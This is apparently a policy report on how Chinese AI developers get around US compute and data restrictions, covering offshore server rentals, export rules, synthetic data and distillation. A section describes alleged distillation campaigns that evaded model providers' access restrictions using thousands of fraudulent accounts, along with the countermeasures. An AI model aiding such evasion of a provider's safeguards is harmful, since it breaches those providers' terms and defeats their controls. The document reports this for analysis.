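Several companies usually stand between Nvidia and a Chinese user. Server makers and other vendors sell servers containing Nvidia's chips to data-centre operators or investors. Huang and Lin spoke to a director of a Malaysian family office that had put $5 million into a fund for leasing AI servers. The fund found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers and installed them in a Malaysian data centre. In such arrangements, one company owns the building, another owns the servers and a third rents the servers from their owner.

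The Chinese developer had used the same data centre in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began to check more strictly who was using their chips, and late that year the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

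The data centre's request suggests that it knew who its customer was. The operator would have learned nothing new from a duty to identify the people behind a shell company, but it needed a reason to turn the customer away.

### Which law did the data break?

Chinese law treats carrying hard drives abroad as an export of data, just like an upload. If the drives held important data or enough personal data, the developer needed a security assessment before the engineers left Beijing. Huang and Lin mention no such assessment, and no Chinese authority is known to have objected to the trip. The developer may not have needed an assessment if the files were public or contained little about people in China. Asked about the reports, the Chinese foreign ministry said it required companies to obey local laws and opposed coercing other countries into restricting cooperation with China.

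The Malaysian trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). It added that Malaysia did not classify Nvidia servers as controlled goods and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions", although circumventing export controls was illegal. The engineers had split their drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs, having used a single piece of luggage the year before, but Malaysia has no general ban on bringing in data. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to export American AI chips. The rule did not affect chips that stayed in Malaysia and were used to serve foreign customers.

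The United States had no obvious authority over files a Chinese company took from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur. The US government also considered renting the servers generally lawful. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and it repeated this in 2014.

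An exporter, however, already needed a licence to sell the chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. A vendor that knowingly bought servers on the Chinese developer's behalf might therefore have broken the law, while a Malaysian operator that bought them for its own business and later rented them out probably had not. In May 2025 the Commerce Department also warned American companies to take steps to stop customers from training Chinese models on American chips. Huang and Lin concluded that the layers of intermediaries made it unclear whether anyone was violating American rules.

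### Training abroad becomes normal

China's largest technology companies soon adopted the practice. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) named Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. According to OODA Loop's article of the same title, two people with direct knowledge said such training had increased steadily since April 2025, when Washington moved to restrict the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. A data-centre operator in Singapore called the business "all legally compliant". Investing.com's *Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI training to Southeast Asia amid US chip bans* (2025) reported that DeepSeek was an exception and kept training in China, where it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the restrictions.

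The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimated that 32% of data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had Chinese owners or tenants. The share would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. In Malaysia and Thailand the share was above 45%. These figures cover all kinds of computing, including servers that only run apps. The two biggest Chinese-linked operators, Bridge and DayOne, depend mainly on ByteDance.

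Garcia Herrero also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing power rented abroad made up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two thirds of the rented power came from Southeast Asia, so machines there supplied roughly 15% of China's total.

All of these numbers are uncertain because cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

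The US government began paying closer attention after Moonshot released Kimi K3. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an American agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad. By November, Chinese companies were trying to reserve overseas capacity before new rules arrived, according to an account that Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) attributes to three unnamed people.

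### The American rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while the public can comment on it, until 19 January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, but BIS has to enforce it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a researcher who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

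The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts rentals of computing power by controlling chip exports. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese developer therefore counts as Chinese. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by refusing to ask who will use the computing power.

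An operator that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts providing that much computing power to such customers. This applies even if the operator took no part in the original purchase, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832:

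12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips, or about 95 servers

The 300 servers in Malaysia would have exceeded this limit three times over, assuming they held H100s. A developer that stayed just below it would need more than a year for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Dividing the work between neighbouring buildings would not avoid the limit, because operators must add up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share workloads over a network. It is less clear whether this definition covers servers that a customer rents from several unrelated operators and connects itself.

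Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if they expect no Chinese customers. The bureau considers these five countries to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. This favours American cloud companies over local competitors in Southeast Asia.

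Data-centre operators have to investigate their customers, including direct and indirect owners, which ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes as a duty to identify end users. Operators that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case. Chips in transit on 19 November could still arrive under the old terms until 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

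The bureau exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses videos on a social network, because it considers them less of a security threat. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest, so the exemption could be very valuable to the company.

### Doubts about enforcement

The rule had some effect within weeks. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled. SemiAnalysis thought Chinese laboratories might move training back to China and use overseas servers to run the finished models. The training data would then stay in China without any new data law, but developers would have to train on weaker chips. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading Chinese chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55% to 75% below the H100.

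Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates that strict enforcement would double America's lead over China in computing power in 2027, from six times to twelve times. That scenario also includes a crackdown on chip smuggling and an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, so the remote-access rule alone would have a smaller effect. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy is more likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree.

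The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, gives reason for doubt. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but the department did not add it and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, its export blacklist, until 23 November 2026. By then the affair had become a scandal and Nvidia's chief executive had lost his job over it. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The two countries' trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, and American officials could easily offer licences as a concession in the talks.

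Operators that already have their chips may also defy the bureau and keep serving Chinese customers without a licence after February. The stated consequence is "future export restrictions", a threat that is severe mainly for companies that plan to expand. Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable. The bureau has more leverage over governments, since countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips.

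A Chinese developer might instead rent servers inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage this. The November rule applies only to exports or transfers within a foreign country, so it does not obviously cover chips that never leave the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap by bringing remote access under export law, but so far only the House of Representatives has passed it.

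### Could a data centre check the data?

A government could in principle have tried to control the data carried in suitcases, by requiring travellers to declare large quantities of data or requiring data centres to inspect what customers load onto their servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim of the November rule as bringing controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. That aim alone suggests regulating access to the chips, but there are also good practical reasons not to regulate the data.

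American export law applies to American technology anywhere in the world, so the bureau can claim authority over an Nvidia server in Malaysia, but it has no similar claim over Chinese data. The developer could also have replaced much of a confiscated dataset, or sent another copy, but it could not easily have replaced 300 servers. A data centre can also monitor its machines much more easily than its customers' files.

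| What an operator might want to know | Can it find out? |
|---|---|
| How many servers the customer uses, and for how long | Yes, from the contract and its own records |
| How much data arrives | Usually, by measuring network traffic and logging drives |
| Who owns the customer | Partly, from company registers and payments |
| Whether the servers train a language model or recommend videos | Partly, from patterns of power use and network traffic |
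| What the files contain | Not if the customer encrypts them and controls the servers |
| Where the files came from | Rarely |

Many customers rent whole servers and run their own software on them, so they can encrypt their drives and decrypt the data only while the chips are using it. The H100 has a "confidential computing" mode designed to protect data from the machine's owner. If an operator banned encryption, banks and hospitals would switch to other providers, and some privacy laws would require them to.

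An inspector would not learn much from reading the files either. A cleaned web corpus looks the same whether a company in Beijing or in Boston prepared it. Chinese text would be a poor clue in Malaysia and Singapore, where many local companies use the language. The inspector could compare files with a list of forbidden datasets, such as stolen medical records, but this works reliably only for exact copies. Converting text into tokens before the trip would defeat a simple comparison.

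The recommender exemption creates a similar problem for the November rule, because the operator has to know what the chips are doing. ByteDance could rent servers to recommend videos and later use some of them to train a language model. The operator might notice a change in traffic between the servers, but only if it were looking for one, and it would risk losing a large customer by asking about the change.

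The amount of incoming data could still be a useful warning sign in customer checks. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 2,400 chips costs about $3.5 million a month. An operator should look more closely at a newly registered company that can pay that much and sends four people with 60 hard drives, even if the operator never learns what is on them.

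## Synthetic data and training on another model's outputs

A developer with plenty of chips but too little data can have a model write more, without moving any data across a border. The model can rewrite existing text, invent problems whose answers a program can check, or build simulated workplaces. The developer can also train on the answers of somebody else's stronger model, a method called distillation. All of these methods still need something from people or the physical world, so they replace some kinds of data much better than others.

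### Rewriting existing text

A web page about vaccines may contain useful facts but be badly written and full of advertisements. A developer can have a model rewrite the page clearly in the style of an encyclopedia, or turn it into questions and answers. The developer can also generate several versions of a good page, so that the new model is trained on the same facts in different words.

Moonshot's *Kimi K2* report describes a small test of this. An early version of the model answered 23.8% of short factual questions correctly after training on the same encyclopedia text ten times, and 28.9% after training once on each of ten rewritten versions.

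Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, ran a far larger experiment, mostly at Meta. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text came from Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral produced the synthetic text, which was either rewritten web pages or newly invented textbook chapters. They then measured each model's loss, meaning how badly it predicted English text it had not seen, and fitted this formula for models with 1 billion parameters:

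L(D) = B / D^β + E

L is the loss and D is the number of training tokens. B and β describe how fast more data reduces the loss, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%.

| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Only rewritten pages | No faster |
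| One third rewritten pages, two thirds web text | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Only textbook chapters | Clearly worse |
| One third textbook chapters, two thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbook chapters, one third web text | Worse |

The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. The speed-up of 5 to 10 times was measured against unfiltered web text. Serious developers already clean their web data, so they would probably gain less. The advantage of synthetic text also shrank somewhat as the models grew, and the largest model in the experiment was hundreds of times smaller than a frontier model.

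A developer doesn't need a frontier model to do the rewriting. Kang and colleagues found that text from a generator with 8 billion parameters was better than text from one with 3 billion, but going up to 70 billion brought no further improvement. Suppose a developer rewrote 5 trillion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model. The model would process about 10 trillion tokens, counting both reading and writing, and it needs roughly two operations per parameter per token when it isn't learning:

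2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10 × 10¹² = 1.6 × 10²³ operations

This is less than 2% of the compute behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of chip time would be higher because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training, but any developer near the frontier could do it. The method still needs real pages to start from, and it can't add a fact that neither the page nor the generator contains.

### Problems with checkable answers

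Developers can make more use of synthetic data in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. A model writes a problem, often starting from a textbook passage or public code, and attempts it many times. A program compares the final number with a known answer, runs the code against tests, or checks each step of a formal proof. The developer then trains on only the attempts that pass, or uses the checker to reward the model during reinforcement learning.

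The model can therefore improve on its own average performance. If it solves a problem once in 50 attempts, the checker finds that one solution, and training makes similar solutions more likely.

Finding enough varied problems is harder. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes SynthLLM, a system that turns ordinary pre-training documents into mathematics questions. It combines concepts from different documents so that the questions are more varied than rewritten textbook exercises. Performance improved predictably with more of this data but levelled off at around 300 billion tokens, which is small for a pre-training corpus but very large for post-training.

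People still have to supply the documents and make sure the checker is right. If a model writes both a program and its tests, it can make the same mistake in both, and the developer will then reward wrong answers.

### Generated environments

A model can also build the kind of simulated workplaces that vendors sell. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 (2025) describes an agent that does this. The agent receives a type of task, such as planning a trip, and collects or invents data for a small database. It writes tools for using the database, then a simple task, a solution and a program that checks the result. It then gradually makes the task harder, adding tools where necessary.

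DeepSeek made 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks in this way. When it trained a version of V3.2 with reinforcement learning on these tasks alone, the model improved on outside tests of tool use. Training only on coding and search tasks, which use more real material, did not bring the same improvement.

Trip planning suits this method because a program can check whether the hotel is within budget and the train leaves after the meeting. Checking whether a merger agreement protects the client is harder to automate. Moonshot's pipeline for Kimi K2 used a model to grade attempts against written criteria, but somebody has to know what the criteria should be. Moonshot also started with more than 3,000 real software tools, then generated over 20,000 synthetic ones.

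The difference between expert-made and synthetic data is also becoming less clear. Dagher reports that American vendors now use frontier models to generate data and judge attempts, and that Mercor spends more on tokens than on its employees. If much of a vendor's work is using models well, Chinese developers may be able to copy more of it than the vendors' lists of bankers and lawyers suggest.

### Model collapse

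Synthetic data can damage the models trained on it, but many people no longer expect it to ruin them. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model, used its output to train the next one, and repeated this for several generations. The models first lost rare words and facts, and later ones produced repetitive nonsense, a decline the team called "model collapse". The damage was much smaller when the team kept 10% of the original text in each round.

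Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They pointed out that developers usually add synthetic data to real data rather than throw the real data away. In a simple statistical model, let e be the error after training on real data alone. If each generation replaces all earlier data, the error after n rounds is n × e, which grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the mistakes from round i make up only a fraction 1/i of the total data, and the error is:

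e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²) < 1.65 × e

The error thus stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. Experiments with language models gave the same pattern.

Kang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 1% synthetic data harmed a small model trained on children's stories. In their own experiment, Kang and colleagues found no such harm from rewritten pages but some of the predicted damage from the textbook chapters. They tested only one round of training, so they can't rule out slower damage over many generations.

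Developers have built strong models, such as K2-Horizon, with large amounts of synthetic text despite the risk of model collapse. They filter this text and mix it with real text. The remaining danger is mostly that a generator may leave out rare material, such as small languages and obscure facts, without anyone noticing.

### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer writes prompts covering the skills it wants and collects a stronger model's answers. It discards answers that are wrong or badly written, then trains its own model to predict the rest token by token. The stronger model is called the "teacher" and the new one the "student". Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

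The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning as well as its conclusion, because the student can then imitate both. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a test by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 80.4% of the real software faults in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning fixed 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective, but the summaries are still valuable.

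In the best-documented public example, from January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, mostly from its R1 model, to train smaller models built by Alibaba and Meta. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with several student models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on tests of competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
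|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning but no teacher. That version scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled one. This is close to a fair test of the teacher's effect, because both versions started from the same model. The gap was smaller on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge: the distilled version scored 62.1% and the other 55.0%.

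Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI. At four bytes per token, that is about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing the same. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts it called fraudulent. It said DeepSeek targeted Claude's reasoning and its grading of other answers, while Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use.

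In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The numbers were much larger by September, when Anthropic blamed seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the September figures for five of them.

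| Developer | Period | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |
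| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba's two periods overlap, so its figures can't simply be added.

The amount of text is hard to judge from the number of exchanges. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who visited the Chinese laboratories, estimated that the first 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, or about 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. At that rate, DeepSeek's original 150,000 exchanges would be only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, roughly the amount needed to distil R1 into a student model. Alibaba's 151 million would be 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or about 4% to 12% of the size of DeepSeek-V4's pre-training corpus. That would be a major source of training data if Alibaba used most of it for training.

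Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. But it has commercial reasons to portray its rivals as copiers, and it supports the chip controls that it says distillation undermines. Outsiders can't check its counts or see how much of the traffic was used in training.

### The replies from China and Washington

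The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published. DeepSeek addressed an earlier version of the accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, since people often post such answers online, but it doesn't address what Anthropic alleges about 2026.

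China's Ministry of Commerce replied more forcefully. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry called the American claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The charge of double standards has some merit. Fortune (2026) discussed the February allegations alongside Anthropic's own copyright settlement with authors. But the ministry's defence of the technique does not address Anthropic's main complaint, which is about fake accounts and breaches of its terms.

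The US government has mostly issued warnings. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish such distillation. The next day, in a memorandum, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities of "industrial-scale campaigns". On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun.

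The US government had little existing law to enforce against unauthorised distillation. American export controls did not cover the practice in June, according to *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted that by mid-October the Commerce Department had not put any developer on its Entity List over the allegations. It appears not to have done so by early December either.

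The companies have done more themselves. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), which criticises the American position, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a way to coordinate their defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes early evidence that new measures cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. These measures protect the model's reasoning and block suspicious requests, and they mistakenly block fewer than one harmless request in 1,000. Anthropic says it also gave up meaningful revenue, because distillers are paying customers.

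A model's outputs are easier to control than most training data because the model's owner generates them on request. When a Chinese developer asks Claude a question, the answer crosses a border, but Anthropic keeps a record of the account and can refuse the next request, whereas the owner of a leaked dataset can't retrieve the copies. However, a developer training on these outputs can switch to another company's model, so one American company with lax controls could undo much of what the others' controls achieve.

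### How much does distillation save?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case that distillation matters. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that Chinese developers can have American models write training data, explain their reasoning, clean datasets and grade answers during reinforcement learning. Because this work runs on American servers, Chinese developers can use their own scarce compute for something else.

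The direct saving is probably small. Suppose a laboratory collects 100 billion tokens and would otherwise have generated them with a model that has 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

2 × 49 × 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁹ ≈ 10²² operations

That is about a thousandth of the compute used to train V4-Pro. Even a teacher 20 times larger would only bring it to 2%.

The larger saving comes from needing fewer attempts. If the laboratory's own model solves a difficult task 2% of the time, it needs about 50 attempts on average to get one good solution, while a teacher model that succeeds half the time needs about two. The laboratory also avoids many of the experiments needed to find a working training method, and most developers spend more compute on experiments than on the final training run.

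Epoch AI tentatively concluded from several examples that distillation could cut the compute needed for broad capabilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The Olmo 3 team, for example, beat comparable open models with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only part of its method. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so distillation would narrow that gap without closing it. For a narrow skill such as competition mathematics, the saving can be far larger.

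A model also can't easily surpass another model by imitating its outputs. American companies could keep their best models private, and a laboratory that wants a capable agent still has to run its own reinforcement learning. Kyle Chan, who testified to Congress in April 2026, described distillation as one of several ways that Chinese laboratories cope with scarce compute. These laboratories also store models at lower numerical precision so that the models run on fewer chips.

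CNAS acknowledges that nobody can yet measure the effect on Chinese models. As with the vendors' environments, only the developers could run a proper experiment. CNAS instead infers that there is a benefit, because well-run companies in a fierce market wouldn't make such an effort without one. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the companies save a few weeks or a year.

The timing is another reason not to give distillation too much credit for Chinese models' progress. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington think tank, tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. American agencies date the distillation campaigns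 to at least late 2024, and the largest known ones took place in 2026. Most of the catching up therefore came before most of the documented distillation, although earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed.

Better evidence may come from cases where distillation becomes harder. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that stronger safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. The new American rule on overseas chips could push the release into 2027. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If both accounts are right, losing access to a teacher model delayed one release by months at most and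 did not stop the company's progress.

### Teachers that anyone can download

No state can stop a developer from training on the outputs of a model it already has on its own computers. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that expressly permits distillation, which means using the model's outputs to train another model. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have also published the weights of strong models. A laboratory in Hangzhou, Paris or Bengaluru can run one of these models privately and generate as many training examples as its chips allow. The company that released the model never sees the prompts and can't cut off access by closing an account.

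Downloaded weights also give the student more information than an online service does. The developer can see the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token and train the student to match all of those probabilities instead of only the chosen token.

Model outputs already flow both ways between the United States and China. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron post-training dataset, published in 2025, includes answers from the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen. *Two Loops* (2026), from the congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), finds that openness helps Chinese laboratories build on each other's work faster. If one of them distils an American model and publishes the result, the others can learn from it without contacting an American server.

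Open models are usually somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, so they don't fully replace a teacher like Claude. But even a perfect ban on outputs from American models would leave every developer with open teachers only some months behind the frontier, and those teachers would keep improving as long as companies kept publishing new weights.

### Which data can a model replace?

| Data a developer can't get | Possible substitute | What the substitute still needs | Quality of the substitute |
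|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | Rewritten pages | A large amount of real text | Good in a mixture |
| Mathematics and code | Generated problems, distillation | Reliable checkers and varied starting material | Strong |
| Routine office tasks | Generated environments, distillation | Real software and clear rules for success | Fairly good |
| Tacit professional work | Distillation, model-written cases | Experts who can recognise good work | Weaker |
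| Physical and biological measurements | Simulation, predictions from existing models | New measurements to learn from and test against | Weak where theory is poor |

The evidence is strongest for mathematics and code. The R1 experiment showed a large gain with the same starting model, and public repositories contain many tasks that already have tests. If a border rule covered only this kind of data, a capable developer would probably need little more than some computing time to replace it.

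Professional work is harder to judge because nobody has published a fair comparison between expert-made and generated tasks. A lawyer often knows that a clause is dangerous because of an old, unpublished dispute. A stronger model may have learned some of this knowledge from expert data, and a student model trained on its outputs can then learn it too. CNAS suggests that Chinese laboratories distil American models partly because their own expert-data industry is weak. If so, blocking both expert-data vendors and model outputs would have a greater effect than blocking either one, since each can partly replace the other.

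Model-generated data is least useful when the missing data is a measurement. DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 was trained partly on its own predictions for about 350,000 protein sequences. This was possible only because it had first been trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Tesla's simulations of Chinese streets were a poor replacement for video of the real streets. A model can generate a million plausible patient records, but it can't determine which patients with a rare gene variant actually fell ill.

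## Export controls on chips and model weights, judged by the same test

A developer can generate much of the data that a border rule keeps from it, but it can't generate chips, so the United States has concentrated its controls on chips since October 2022. In January 2025 it also tried to control model weights, which are as easy to copy as any dataset but usually stay with one company until it releases them. The four questions asked about data apply to both chips and weights.

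### Thresholds, licences and listed companies

Exporters need a licence from BIS to send China any chip above the bureau's performance threshold. For most of the period since 2022, BIS refused applications by default, so the requirement amounted to a ban.

Under the October 2022 threshold, a chip needed a licence if its TPP, the measure of speed that BIS also uses for rented computing power, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Connection speed mattered because the chips in a large training run constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100 exceeded the first limit and met the second. Nvidia then made the A800, which calculated just as fast but communicated at 400 gigabytes per second, and later a similar version of the H100 called the H800. Nvidia could legally sell both in China until October 2023.

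BIS then dropped the connection test. Any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 now needed a licence, and slower chips could need one because of their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The limit was a density of 1.6 for chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more, and 3.2 for those between 1,600 and 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed just below these limits:

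TPP: 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second × 8 bits = 2,368

Density: 2,368 ÷ 814 mm² ≈ 2.9

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing speed, which made it poor for training models. But its memory is larger and faster, and memory often limits how quickly a trained model can generate text, so the H20 was good for running models.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB per second) | Sales to China |
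|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence needed, with case-by-case review since January 2026 |

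The Entity List restricts exports by company name rather than by performance, and suppliers need a licence to send a listed company any item that American export law covers. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and has continued to release strong models, so a listing alone does not stop a developer. A listed company can also buy through an affiliate with another name. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to affiliates in 2025, but its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) soon paused the change until 9 November 2026.

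### Reversals on particular chips

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from these sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

That December, President Trump went much further and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents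 and weaker chips, provided they were already on sale in the United States. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

BIS also caused confusion about whether the licence requirement covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Greenberg Traurig, the requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they operate, dates from November 2023. A January 2025 rule moved it to a different part of the regulations, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that the headquarters requirement had applied all along. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether there had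 ever been a gap. BIS allowed data centres that had received chips without a valid licence to keep using them until further notice.

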